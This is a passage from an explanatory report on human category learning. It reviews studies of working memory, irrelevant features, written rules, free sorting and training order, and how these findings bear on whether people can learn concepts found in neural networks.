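In 2011, Stephan Lewandowsky tested people's working memory and had them learn all six types. Lloyd, Sanborn and colleagues (2017) report in *Why Does Higher Working Memory Capacity Help You Learn?* that people with higher capacity tended to make fewer errors on every type. A single underlying ability, closely related to scores on four memory tests, was enough to describe how people differed across the six types.

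This is awkward for COVIS, in which only the explicit system needs working memory. But people can memorise eight simple items, or get by with partial rules, so the six types don't separate the two proposed systems well. Lewandowsky, Yang and colleagues therefore used striped discs, which are much harder to memorise, in *Working Memory Does Not Dissociate Between Different Perceptual Categorization Tasks* (2012). Over three sessions, 111 students in Taiwan learned three categories with a one-dimension rule and three with a diagonal boundary. They also took three memory tests, including one in which they checked sums while trying to remember a series of letters.

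After the researchers corrected for measurement error, working memory correlated at 0.52 with learning in both kinds of task, so it accounts for about 27% of the differences in learning between people. A model with no connection between working memory and the diagonal tasks fitted the data clearly worse. Without the correction, scores on any one memory test correlated with scores on the learning tasks at between 0.07 and 0.31, so a single memory test is a poor predictor of how fast a person will learn a concept.

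An earlier study by Marci DeCaro and her colleagues (2008), by contrast, reported that people with higher working-memory capacity did worse on information-integration tasks. Critics objected that its standard for having learned a category was too lax. *When and how less is more* (DeCaro, Carlson and colleagues, 2009) used a stricter standard and found that higher capacity went with better performance on both kinds of task. *More is generally better* (2017), which reports two experiments with 160 people in total, also found no sign of a learning system that works independently of working memory.

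In *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Roark and Chandrasekaran, 2023), the same people learned both kinds of category with sounds, 86 people in one experiment and 93 in another. Higher working memory capacity again helped with both, and the researchers detected no difference in how much. However, very few people seemed to combine the dimensions, even in the task that called for it. If nearly everyone looks for rules, working memory should help in both tasks whichever theory is right. The results of *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* are ambiguous for the same reason. Doing a memory task at the same time harmed both kinds of learning, but most people were using rules throughout.

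This objection applies less to the experiment with discs, because many people in it did appear to combine the dimensions, and higher capacity helped them do so. The experiment still relies on the method of inferring strategies that Edmunds and colleagues criticised. When predicting difficulty, it is safer to assume that a heavy memory load will slow learning whether or not people can state the rule.

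Working memory capacity seems to have less influence on which strategy people choose. *Whichever way you choose to categorize, working memory helps you learn* (2012) found that capacity predicted how fast people learned but not which strategy they used. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave people five learning tasks and found that some tended to look for rules and others to remember examples. This tendency was unrelated to working memory, although some earlier studies had found a link.

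Lloyd and colleagues suggest that capacity limits how many candidate rules a person can consider at the same time. In their simulations, each learner held between 1 and 100 candidates, dropped those that fitted the examples badly and tried small changes to the rest. Learners with more candidates improved faster, though holding more than about 20 helped little. Type I was easiest for the simulated learners and type VI hardest, but type II was no easier than types III to V. If the idea is right, people learning from examples must hold more in mind than people who have been told the rule, because they also have to keep track of other candidate rules.

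### Features an item has and features a rule needs

The rule "squares are A" uses one feature, however many features the items have. Formula length counts only the features in the rule, but a learner who doesn't know the rule yet also has to search through the others. With 16 two-valued features, there are 65,536 possible items.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether extra features make learning harder. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2019), in *Do Additional Features Help or Hurt Category Learning?*, suspected that the answer depends on the category. They had 886 people sort drawings of amoebas with 4, 10 or 16 kinds of leg, each of which came in two versions. In every condition, one leg predicted the category with 90% accuracy. The other legs were useless for some people, 70% accurate for others, and 90% accurate for the rest. Everyone had 100 trials with feedback.

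The table compares people who saw 16 features with people who saw 4. The last column gives the accuracy of an ideal learner who weighed every feature correctly, calculated from the percentages in the design.

| Other features | Change in people's accuracy, from 4 features to 16 | Best possible accuracy, with 4 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | 15 points lower | 90% and 90% |
| 70% accurate | 11 points lower | 91% and 97% |
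| 90% accurate | no reliable change | 97% and almost 100% |

Extra features clearly harmed learning when only one feature mattered, and most of the harm came as the number of features rose from 4 to 10. The middle row is more surprising, because people did worse with additional legs even though those legs carried information that an ideal learner would have used to do better. Vong and colleagues explain all three results by a limit on how many features people can learn about and use at a time. Any few features are enough when all of them are good guides, but when one is much better than the rest, people have to find it.

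Aaron Hoffman and Gregory Murphy reported in 2006 that extra features could even help people learn when every feature indicated the right category. The amoeba experiment didn't show this benefit, but it also found that such features did no harm.

Doing a second task while learning can make it harder to ignore irrelevant features. In *A Causal Link between Working Memory Capacity and Attention Distribution*, adults learned new categories while monitoring a series of digits. They found the features that mattered but kept looking at features they didn't need.

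Photographs and sentences have far more features than drawings of amoebas, so people may take a long time to find a machine concept that depends on one small detail, even though its formula contains only one feature. Pointing out the detail, or starting with items that vary in few other ways, should help. A concept with many overlapping signs may be easier to learn than its long description suggests. These predictions rest on experiments with drawings.

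### Applying written rules

People who are given a written rule don't have to search for it, but a complicated rule still takes effort to use. The most direct measurements of this effort come from experiments in 2018 and 2019. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues asked people to check whether a recommendation followed from a set of rules. Lage and colleagues (2019), several of whom had worked on the earlier study, added two other kinds of question.

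The rules were presented as the output of a machine-learning system that had studied aliens, but Lage and colleagues wrote them by hand to imitate such output. Under one rule, an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. In another version, the rules matched symptoms with medicines. People had to work out a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one condition would change the answer. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

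Some rule sets defined a new concept in one line and used its name in others. The table shows how much each change added to the average time for a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Food version | Medicine version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds, not reliable | 1.9 seconds, not reliable |
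| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Writing the concepts out in full instead of naming them | 7.9 seconds less | 13.0 seconds less |

A new concept therefore added about as much time as five or six extra lines. The effects of extra lines and terms were statistically reliable in only one of the two versions. None of the changes reliably affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so people who found the rules difficult took longer over them.

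People did better without the names, which is surprising because a name should turn a long condition into one chunk. But each name appeared only twice after its definition, and the next question concerned a different alien with different rules, so people had to look up every new name and never had time to get used to it. A coined word for a machine concept may also hinder people at first and help only if they use it often.

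The rules also stayed on the screen, so people could reread them. The experiments measured how long it takes to find and combine written information, and they don't show how many rules people could apply from memory. Complexity has affected accuracy in other work. In a study published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues asked people to predict a model's estimate of a home's value. People did this less accurately when the model used eight features than when it used two, even though they could see how it worked.

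### How to count the load of a concept

No standard method exists for counting the load of a machine concept. The experiments suggest a rough one:

1. Write the rule as a person would use it and count the features it needs.
2. Look for two features that a person could replace with the answer to one yes-or-no question. This works if their four combinations fall into two groups, and exchanging one combination for another in the same group never changes the concept's answer.
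3. Repeat this until nothing more combines, and note the largest number of features or answers that a person has to consider in a single step.
4. Record separately how many exceptions and new definitions the person has to remember, and how many irrelevant features the items have.

The concept "outdoors, with an animal or a person or both" depends on three features. One question ("Is there an animal or a person?") can replace the last two, because it makes no difference whether the photograph has an animal, a person or both. The learner then has to consider only that answer and whether the photograph was taken outdoors.

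Applied to the six types, the method gives these counts:

| Type | Features the rule needs | Most to consider in one step |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 |
| II | 2 | 2 |
| III | 3 | 3 |
| IV | 3 | 3 |
| V | 3 | 2 |
| VI | 3 | 2 |

In type V, for instance, a person can first check whether the item is small and white. If it isn't, it belongs to A when it is a square, and if it is, it belongs to A when it is a triangle.

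After regrouping, type VI looks easier than type IV, although people usually find it harder to learn. The last column therefore describes only the effort of applying a rule someone already knows. The number of features a rule needs is a better guide to how hard it is to learn from examples, but a crude one, because it is the same for types III to VI. The method also assumes that people carry forward only yes-or-no answers. Someone could simplify type IV too by counting how many of the properties large, black and square an item has.

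Going by the experiment with bar graphs, a concept that still requires holding four things in mind in one step deserves a warning, and people probably need help to apply one that requires five. If the concept is a trade-off between continuous features, such as gloss and roundness, all of those features count towards the same step. These thresholds come from people reading graphs, and nobody has checked them on concepts from networks.

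### Notes, diagrams and practice

Written notes remove the need to remember a rule and its exceptions, but they help less with relating features. The bar graphs displayed all the data, and people still failed with five variables. A more useful aid divides the work into steps and records the result of each. With a score sheet, for example, people add up points for five features, so they make five small judgements instead of one five-way judgement. This works only if they can judge each feature separately.

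Someone who sorts images well with a score sheet beside them may be unable to do it from memory. A researcher should therefore test people with whatever aids they will have when they use the concept.

Practice can turn a combination that once took effort into a single chunk, as it has with "FBI" for most English speakers. Some evidence suggests that working memory then matters less. *Individual differences in working memory* (2024) followed people learning to tell apart the speech sounds of a foreign language, in three sessions one and two months apart. Among those who learned the sounds at all, the link between working memory capacity and accuracy was somewhat weaker in the later sessions. Capacity was also generally unrelated to how well people remembered the categories between sessions or recognised them when a new speaker said the sounds.

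## How people sort examples without instruction

To find out what a network feature responds to, researchers often look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and try to see what they have in common. Unlike people learning a category in the laboratory, they get no feedback. The closest task psychologists have studied is free classification, in which people group unlabelled items in whatever way seems natural.

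### One set of animals, two groupings

Many everyday categories have a family resemblance structure, in which each member has most of the typical features but no feature is common to all. Rosch and Mervis asked people to list the properties of members of everyday categories, and found that the members people considered most typical shared the most properties with the others. Psychologists therefore expected people to form family resemblance groups when sorting examples without instruction.

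*Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson, 1987) tested how people sort examples without instruction, using drawings of ten imaginary animals. People could group the animals by overall resemblance or by any one feature, such as head shape.

| Animal | Head | Legs | Markings | Tail | By resemblance | By head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
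| 1 | round | 4 | stripes | long | A | A |
| 2 | round | 4 | stripes | short | A | A |
| 3 | round | 4 | spots | long | A | A |
| 4 | round | 8 | stripes | long | A | A |
| 5 | angular | 4 | stripes | long | A | B |
| 6 | angular | 8 | spots | short | B | B |
| 7 | angular | 8 | spots | long | B | B |
| 8 | angular | 8 | stripes | short | B | B |
| 9 | angular | 4 | spots | short | B | B |
| 10 | round | 8 | spots | short | B | A |

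Grouping by resemblance puts more similar animals together than grouping by head does. When the animals are grouped by resemblance, two in the same group share 2.4 of the four features on average, and two in different groups share 1.28. When they are grouped by head, the averages are 2.2 and 1.44.

The researchers gave students all the animals at once and asked for two equal groups that seemed natural or sensible. In the first experiment, every student sorted by a single feature. To encourage sorting by resemblance, the researchers then added two more features, drew every long tail differently, and told students to use all the properties. They also said the animals came from two genetically related groups, and in one version pointed out the best-adapted member of each. In these follow-up experiments, 100 of the 102 students who sorted drawings still used one feature.

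People sorted by a single feature less often when the examples were descriptions of personalities, but only one of 40 students sorted these by resemblance. Many sorted by how likeable the people described seemed, or by some other impression.

In another experiment, each feature had three values, so no single feature divided the animals neatly in two. Some students still sorted by one feature, splitting the animals with medium tails by looking for tiny differences in length. Eight of the 41 students produced the resemblance groups, but only one of them described a method based on overall resemblance.

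### When people combine properties

Medin and colleagues found that people were more likely to sort by properties that occurred together when they could see why those properties belonged together. In one experiment, students sorted lists of symptoms that included two pairs whose members always occurred together. One pair was easy to connect, such as dizziness and earache, and the other was not. Of 38 students, 21 sorted by the pair that was easy to connect, seven by the other pair, and only four by a single symptom.

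A later experiment reused the structure of the ten animals, but described people with traits related to being outgoing or shy. Ten of 14 students sorted by resemblance when the descriptions used different words for similar traits, but only three of 12 did when the same few words recurred. In a separate experiment with drawings, students heard that half the animals could fly. Nine of 24 sorted by resemblance, often explaining how the properties would help an animal fly.

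So people most strongly prefer to sort by a single feature when the features are unrelated. This fits the earlier finding that people learned to add up four behaviours more easily when all four were signs of the same trait.

### Changing the procedure

People may form groups whose members resemble each other overall without having compared the items as wholes. Ahn and Medin (1992), in *A Two-Stage Model of Category Construction*, proposed that people first divide the items by one noticeable feature and then assign any leftover items to the groups.

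They tested this with drawings that looked like starfish. In one set, four members of each resemblance group had the group's usual number of arms, either four or seven, and the fifth member had five. The other features followed the same pattern. Someone who first separated the four-armed drawings from the seven-armed ones would have two left, and sorting those by their other features would recreate the resemblance groups. In the second set, for every feature, one drawing had the other group's usual value, so starting with any feature put that drawing in the wrong group.

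The table shows how many people produced the resemblance groups.

| Instruction | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Make two groups of any size | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Make two equal groups | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Make as many groups as you like | none | none |

Similarity alone can't explain these results. Fourteen other people rated how similar the drawings were, and a clustering program found the resemblance groups in every person's ratings of both sets. Yet nobody who sorted the second set produced those groups.

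In 1995, Glenn Regehr and Lee Brooks found that people who saw all the items together preferred to sort them by a single feature. Adding more features, making the features harder to separate, and giving the items a simple theme (angular or rounded shapes) did not change this. But when Regehr and Brooks placed one typical member of each group on the table and had people add the other items one at a time, most people sorted by resemblance. Regehr and Brooks argued that seeing everything at once encourages people to scan the set for a simple rule.

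Milton and Wills, in *The Influence of Stimulus Properties on Category Construction*, repeated the one-at-a-time procedure with the angular and rounded shapes, and 11 of 14 people sorted by resemblance. But with drawings of butterflies, 10 of 14 sorted by a single feature. To find out why, they compared drawings whose parts formed a joined-up object with drawings whose parts stood apart. Across two experiments, one with butterfly-like figures and one with lampshades, 35 of 60 people sorted the separated drawings by resemblance, compared with 15 of 60 for the joined-up ones.

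One might expect the opposite if people sort by resemblance because they perceive an item as a whole. Milton and Wills suggest that people went through the features one by one and counted how many matched each typical item, which is easier when the parts are apart.

### Whether resemblance takes more effort

Brooks proposed in 1978 that people judge by overall similarity when they have little time or attention to spare, because picking out individual features takes effort. Early support came from a task with three items, A, B and C. A and B were identical on one dimension but very different on the other, while B and C were close on both dimensions but identical on neither. People more often paired B with C when they were in a hurry or had something else to remember.

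Wills, Milton and colleagues argue in *Is Overall Similarity Classification Less Effortful Than Single-Dimension Classification?* that this task can't settle the question. The dimension on which the values are identical changes unpredictably, so a person has to look at both dimensions however they choose. Someone who sorts a whole set by one feature can ignore the others.

In *Processes of Overall Similarity Sorting in Free Classification*, Milton, Longmore and Wills used the one-at-a-time procedure instead and found that pressure made sorting by resemblance less common. The last two rows of the table show how often people sorted by resemblance when they sorted ten drawings of boats 12 times.

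| Easier and harder conditions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes or 30 seconds for ten cards | 7 of 12 people | 1 of 12 people |
| Each boat on screen for 4 seconds or 1 second | 58% | 18% |
| Nothing else to remember, or six spoken digits | 46% | 17% |

Wills and colleagues found the same effect of a memory load using a different second task. People who sorted by resemblance from the start also had higher working memory capacity than those who began by sorting on a single feature, and people sorted by resemblance more often when told to respond meticulously. These results fit the idea that people count matching features.

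Brooks may still have been right about the first moments of looking. When Milton and colleagues showed each boat for between 64 and 640 milliseconds, sorting by resemblance was rare at the shortest time, more common at 256 milliseconds, less common at 384 and more common again at 640. The first increase was not quite statistically reliable, but the later fall and rise were. People may form a rough impression of the whole, then pick out one feature, and combine several only if they have time. When people have plenty of time to study examples, sorting by resemblance seems to be the more demanding way to sort.

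### Cultural differences

Most of these experiments tested students in the United States or Britain, so the preference for a single feature might be partly cultural. In 2002, Ara Norenzayan and colleagues reported that European Americans were more likely than East Asians to classify by a rule. People saw a new item and two ready-made groups. Every member of one group shared a particular feature with the new item, while the other group resembled it more overall.

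Murphy, Bosch and Kim (2017) used this task in six experiments. In five of them, Americans recruited online or at a university consistently preferred the group that the item resembled more overall. In the sixth, Korean students mostly went by the single feature when asked which group the item belonged to, but by resemblance when asked which group it was more similar to. The wording didn't have this effect on the Americans, who relied on resemblance more than the Koreans did overall.

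The results do not support the idea that Americans have a special preference for rules. They also show that even Americans often abandon their preference for a single feature when the groups already exist.

### A model of which groupings seem intuitive

In 2002, Emmanuel Pothos and Nick Chater proposed a way to predict the groups people will form. In their simplicity model, people prefer the grouping that gives the shortest description of how similar the items are.

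The description consists of comparisons between pairs, such as whether animals 1 and 2 are more alike than animals 3 and 4. Ten animals form 45 pairs, which makes 990 comparisons. Without groups, recording each result takes one bit, the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer. A grouping saves bits because it implies that any two items in the same group are more alike than any two in different groups. Two groups of five have 20 pairs within them and 25 between them, so the grouping predicts 20 × 25 = 500 comparisons.

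Some of the predictions may be wrong. If *e* out of *u* are, correcting them costs

log₂(*u* + 1) + log₂ C(*u*, *e*) bits,

where C(*u*, *e*) is the number of ways to choose *e* things from *u*. Specifying who belongs to which group costs about 9 more bits here. People should prefer the grouping with the largest saving after these costs.

One can apply this to the ten animals by counting shared features as similarity:

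| Grouping | Predictions right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By resemblance | 356 | 144 | 0 |
| By head | 280 | 168 | 52 |

The model therefore favours the resemblance groups, which almost nobody made when all the animals were in view. If only the head counted towards similarity, grouping by head would get all 500 predictions right. Using the model, like using the Striatal Difficulty Measure, requires knowing which features people attend to.

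The simplicity model has had mixed success in experiments. Pothos and James Close (2008) found that the arrangement of the items affected whether people sorted by one dimension or two, broadly as the model predicted. In 2011, Pothos and colleagues had 169 people sort nine sets of items. For some sets, more than 50 people produced the same grouping, while for others no grouping appeared more than two or three times. People agreed more when the members of each group were close together, and this mattered more than how far apart the groups were. Four of the six models compared fitted the results well, though not perfectly, but the simplicity model was not one of them.

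### Looking at a network feature's top examples

Researchers often see a network feature's top examples all at once, as people did in the experiments where they nearly always sorted by a single property. Suppose the network feature responds only to objects that are both glossy and round. A person may notice that all the top examples are round, call it a detector of round things, and stop looking. They can't discover the mistake from these examples, because every object is round. They would have to see that a matt ball doesn't activate the network feature.

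The claim that people will often make this mistake is an inference. The sorting experiments asked people to divide a mixed set, whereas top examples already form a group. When the groups were ready-made, Americans in the experiments by Murphy, Bosch and Kim preferred resemblance. The properties of real photographs may also be easier to connect than those of invented animals. A direct test would show people the top examples of network features known to depend on a combination of properties, and count how many people named only one.

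People may notice more properties if they look at the examples one at a time, without rushing. Familiarity with the network's usual inputs may also help. *The effect of pre-exposure on overall similarity categorization* (Milton, McLaren and colleagues, 2019) found that people sorted more by resemblance if they had seen the items before, although a short matching exercise had made no difference with the butterflies.

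But a person who considers more properties may include some that the network ignores, so the researcher should also check the activation for objects with only one of the suspected properties, such as glossy boxes and matt balls.

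## Measuring difficulty by teaching the category

A formula's length or a similarity ratio only predicts how hard a concept will be. To check the prediction, a researcher has to teach the concept to people and see how many learn it and how fast. It helps to write down a specific prediction beforehand, such as that more people will learn concept A than concept B within 240 trials.

### Designing the test

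The network's answers serve as the correct labels, which learners see as feedback. The items should cover the feature's full range of activation. If the items have only very high or very low activation, the concept may look easier than it is, because people never see the borderline cases. Half of the items should belong to the concept, so that someone who always gives the same answer scores only 50%.

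Researchers need to keep a random sample of items out of training to measure how well people classify ordinary new cases. They also need to hold out items on which the likely strategies disagree, such as matt balls and glossy boxes for a concept that seems to require both gloss and roundness. To spread such items evenly, Donkin and colleagues divided each region they wanted to test into 25 small cells and sampled one line from each. Accuracy on the familiar lines fell from 83% at the end of training to 78% in the test, so one group's test score should not be compared with another group's training score.

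To put the number of trials on a scale, the researcher also teaches two reference categories made from the same kind of images, an easy one structured like type I and a hard one structured like type VI. If people typically need 50 trials for the easy category, 250 for the hard one and 170 for the machine concept, the concept lies (170 − 50)/(250 − 50), or 60%, of the way from easy to hard. All three need the same mix of new and repeated images, since people can memorise eight repeated images but not hundreds of different ones.

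Training should last long enough for a good share of people to learn the hard reference category, and a small pilot study can establish how long that is. If nobody learns the reference category, a failure to learn the machine concept is hard to interpret. When many people run out of trials, nobody knows how many more they would have needed, so the share who succeed is a safer measure than the average number of trials.

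### What an average can hide

Suppose a machine concept has the structure of type V, in which a one-feature rule is right for six of the eight items and wrong for the other two. Three invented groups of 20 people could all average 75% at the end of training:

| Group | Rule items | Exceptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 follow the one-feature rule | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| 10 have learned everything and 10 are guessing | 75% | 75% | 75% |
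| All 20 get three out of four answers right on every item | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Nobody in the first group has learned the concept, while half of the second group has learned it completely. Scoring rule items and exceptions separately identifies the first group, and each person's score distinguishes the second from the third. Edmunds and colleagues point out a similar problem with comparisons between conditions. If average accuracy falls by ten points, everyone may have got a little worse, or some people may have switched to a poorer strategy.

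It is therefore better to fit a strategy to each person's answers. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, did this with nine candidate strategies, including the one-feature rule, the rule with its exceptions, rules about the wrong feature, and always giving the same answer. If a share ε of a person's *n* answers disagrees with a strategy, the strategy's score is

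BIC = ln *n* − 2[*n*(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) + *n*ε ln ε].

Guessing, the tenth candidate, has nothing to adjust and scores −2*n* ln 0.5. The lowest score wins.

For example, a person who sees 36 rule items and 12 exceptions, and gets 35 of the rule items but only one of the exceptions right, has an accuracy of 75%. The one-feature rule fails to predict two of their answers and scores 20.5. The rule with exceptions fails to predict 12 and scores 57.9, while guessing scores 66.5. Lower scores mean a better fit, so this person is clearly following the one-feature rule. In a block without exceptions, the method can't distinguish the two rules because they predict the same answers.

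### One category, three training orders

Rubruck and colleagues taught a type V category to 207 people recruited online. People judged whether drawings of bugs, which differed in wing shape, body pattern and antennae, were good or bad. Everyone had five blocks of 48 trials with feedback, including 60 exceptions, but the exceptions came at different times for different people. A final test showed each of the eight bugs twice without feedback.

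| Order | People | Exceptions in blocks 1 to 5 | Learned rule and exceptions | Followed only the rule | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 72 | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 65.3% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Mixed | 63 | 12 in each | 44.4% | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| Exceptions first | 72 | 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 | 19.4% | 56.9% | 23.6% |

About two-thirds of people learned the category with the gradual order, but a researcher who had tried only the last order might have concluded that four out of five can't learn it.

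In the mixed group, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block, which is worse than guessing, because the one-feature rule gives the wrong answer for them. By the third block, 47.6% followed only the rule and 25.4% had also learned the exceptions. In the gradual group, 87.5% followed only the rule in the second block, but the share who had learned both the rule and the exceptions rose from 6.9% in that block to 70.8% in the fifth.

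The advantage of the gradual order over the mixed one is reliable, but its size is uncertain. The difference at test was 20.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 36. Each person's label is also based on 16 answers, only four of them to exceptions.

Forgetting may explain part of the results. The exceptions-first group saw no exceptions in the 48 trials before the test, while the gradual group saw 24 shortly before it. The researchers checked this possibility in neural networks but not in people.

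### The matched networks and compression

Rubruck and colleagues trained a small network for each person on the same trials that person had seen. Each network had 32 units between the three inputs and the answer. The researchers added noise to these units, and chose the noise level and learning rate that best reproduced people's average accuracy. At test, 51.4% of the networks had learned the rule and exceptions with the gradual order, 41.3% with the mixed order and 29.2% with exceptions first. The ranking is the same as in people, although the gaps are smaller. The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the chosen settings, because the gradual order helped networks learn exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations the researchers tried.

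Every network then received an extra block with the usual 12 exceptions, as a test for forgetting. The gradual order's advantage in accuracy on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points but remained reliable. Seeing exceptions first was no longer a disadvantage. If people resemble the networks in this respect, a short refresher might have raised the 19.4% considerably.

Rubruck and colleagues explain the gradual order's advantage by how many dimensions a network uses to represent the eight bugs. They measure this with the participation ratio,

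PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the amount of variation along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the bugs differ along only one direction, and 3 if they differ equally along three.

Early in training, the networks arranged the bugs almost entirely along one direction, which matched the rule and put the exceptions on the wrong side. The researchers call this compression. Compression is hard to undo because the neglected features barely affect the network's activations, so mistakes on exceptions lead to only weak corrections. Increasing the share of exceptions during training helps the network separate them along another direction. By the end, the average ratio was 2.37 with the gradual order and 2.27 with the mixed one. The difference is small, but networks with higher ratios also classified exceptions more accurately, with a correlation of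 0.70.

For people, the researchers had to rely on response times. Someone who ignores the features that mark the exceptions should classify all the bugs equally fast. In the third block, when every group saw 12 exceptions, people in the gradual group took 14.7% longer on exceptions than on rule items, compared with 7.8% in the mixed group. This fits the compression account, but it is indirect evidence about what people had in mind.

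### What people learned beforehand

If introducing exceptions gradually helps people move beyond an overly simple rule, it should help most when they have just practised such a rule. Rubruck and colleagues tested this with 1,027 new participants, who first learned to sort bugs of a different colour by either a one-feature rule or an exclusive-or rule about two features. The participants then learned the type V category in the gradual or the mixed order. The table shows how many had learned the rule and exceptions by the last training block.

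| First task | Mixed order | Gradual order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | 41.7% | 78.8% | 37.1 points |
| Exclusive-or | 51.4% | 73.4% | 22.0 points |

The gradual order helped people more when they had already practised the one-feature rule, and the same was true of accuracy on exceptions in the final test. Among these people, those who seemed to concentrate most on the relevant feature also gained most from the gradual order.

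In the networks, the participation ratio was 1.09 after the one-feature task and 2.93 after exclusive-or. When the researchers froze the middle layer so that it couldn't compress anything, the gradual order helped equally after both tasks. This is good evidence that compression causes the difference in networks.

The result also suggests that it is safer to teach each reference category and the machine concept to a different group of people. Someone who has just learned an easy reference category with one relevant feature may look for another one-feature rule when they start on the machine concept.

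### Whether to start with hard items

*Investigating interactions between types of order in categorization* also used a category with a rule and exceptions. According to the paper, this structure probably favours orders that help people find the rule, and information-integration tasks might show the opposite pattern. Spiering and Ashby (2008) had already reported that pattern in *Initial Training With Difficult Items Facilitates Information Integration*. They taught people to sort striped discs with a diagonal boundary, where discs closer to the boundary were harder. People who began with the hardest discs did much better than those who began with the easiest or saw the discs in random order. In a rule-based task, the order made no difference.

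COVIS, the theory of two competing learning systems, may explain this. A rule based on one dimension classifies all the easy discs correctly, but only 80% of the moderate ones and 60% of the hard ones. People who start with easy discs have no reason to give up such a rule, but those who start with hard discs soon find that it fails, so the procedural system should take over earlier.

Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2017), in *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning*, tried to reproduce Spiering and Ashby's effect in four experiments with 176 students. One group began with 150 easy trials and the other with 150 hard ones, and both then had 150 trials with the same items. In all four experiments, the groups did about equally well in this second block. The data were 11 to 20 times as likely, depending on the experiment, if the order made no difference as if it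 had the effect Spiering and Ashby found.

The fourth experiment repeated the full original sequence, which ended with a block containing all the discs. The group that started with hard discs did about five percentage points better, but the evidence was inconclusive. These students had also just practised on easy discs, so even a real difference might come from ending with easy ones.

The original feedback, a harsh, high tone for "wrong" and a lower one for "right", may have confused people. In the two replications that used these tones, six students scored far below chance, so they had apparently learned the categories but attached the wrong answer to each. The results changed depending on whether the analysis included them, and Spiering and Ashby's original paper doesn't make clear whether they excluded such people. When Edmunds and colleagues displayed "Correct" or "Incorrect!" instead,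 nobody made this mistake. Researchers testing a machine concept should use equally plain feedback and check for people who score well below chance.

Edmunds and colleagues also asked students in three of the experiments how they had categorized the discs. The fitted strategies suggested that most had learned the diagonal boundary, but nearly all described a rule, often a complicated one with separate conditions for discs at different angles. Nobody reported using overall similarity or a gut feeling.

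Four attempts to replicate an advantage from starting with hard items failed, so there is little reason to expect one. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* reports that researchers have more often found that people do better on later tests if they start with easy items. One reason may be that easy items show people what to look for. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning are driven by more than dimensional attention* describes an experiment by Harold Pashler and Michael Mozer in which the advantage of starting with easy items disappeared when people knew the relevant dimension beforehand.

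*Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks* (Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2025) compared four training orders with 50 people each. People saw a cloud of moving dots, mostly yellow or mostly blue, that drifted up or down. One key was correct for "yellow and up" or "blue and down", and the other was correct for the remaining combinations (an exclusive-or rule). After 100 training trials, everyone took the same 16 hard test trials, in which only 40% of the dots moved together.

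| Training | People above 65% at test |
|---|---|
| Motion easy to see at first, then gradually harder | 60% |
| Easy and hard trials in random order | 40% |
| Hard trials only | 30% |
| Mostly one half of the combinations first, then mostly the other half | 16% |

In the last condition, people might first see mostly yellow dots and later mostly blue ones. They could do well for a while by attending only to direction, but the correct answers for up and down were reversed for the other colour. In the last 20 training trials, 63% of this group scored above 65%, the second-highest share of the four groups. These training scores badly overestimated what the group had learned.

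### What a failure can show

The difficulty of a category therefore depends on both the category and how it is taught. If most people fail to learn a machine concept from a mixed sequence, the researcher should try other ways of teaching it before deciding that people can't learn it. The researcher can find the one-feature rule that agrees best with the network, start with the items on which the two agree, and then add the others until they make up half of the trials. If no simple rule agrees closely with the network, training can begin with items far from the network's cut-off, provided that people also find them clear. The researcher can also tell people which features matter.

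These suggestions come from experiments with bugs, discs and dots. People can learn the concept if any of them works. If they all fail, that is stronger evidence that people can't learn it, but only for those learners and that amount of practice. Even with the gradual order, about a third of people hadn't learned the two exceptions after 240 trials, yet nearly all the Indiana students learned type V when they had up to 400.

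## Whether neural networks find the same categories hard

If neural networks and people find the same categories hard, networks should mostly pick up categories that people could learn too. Early experiments suggested that networks and people find different categories hard. People learn categories much faster when only one dimension matters, but the standard networks of the time did not.

### Kruschke's rectangles

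Psychologists call a task filtration if the learner needs only one dimension and can ignore the rest, and condensation if the learner has to combine two. In the early 1990s, John Kruschke compared the two using eight rectangles with a line inside. The rectangles had four heights, and the line had four positions. With both numbered from 1 to 4, the design looks like this:

| Height | Line positions | Filtration | Condensation |
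|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | A and A | A and A |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | A and A | A and B |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | B and B | A and B |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | B and B | B and B |

In the filtration task, rectangles with either of the two lower heights belong to category A. In the condensation task, a rectangle belongs to A if its height and line position add up to less than 5.

People learn the filtration task faster, but Kruschke's network learned both tasks at the same rate. The network had one layer of units between input and output and learned by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting each connection according to its share of the error. Each unit computes a weighted sum, so its boundary can lie at any angle, and a boundary that depends on height alone is no easier to learn than any other.

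### How ALCOVE adds attention

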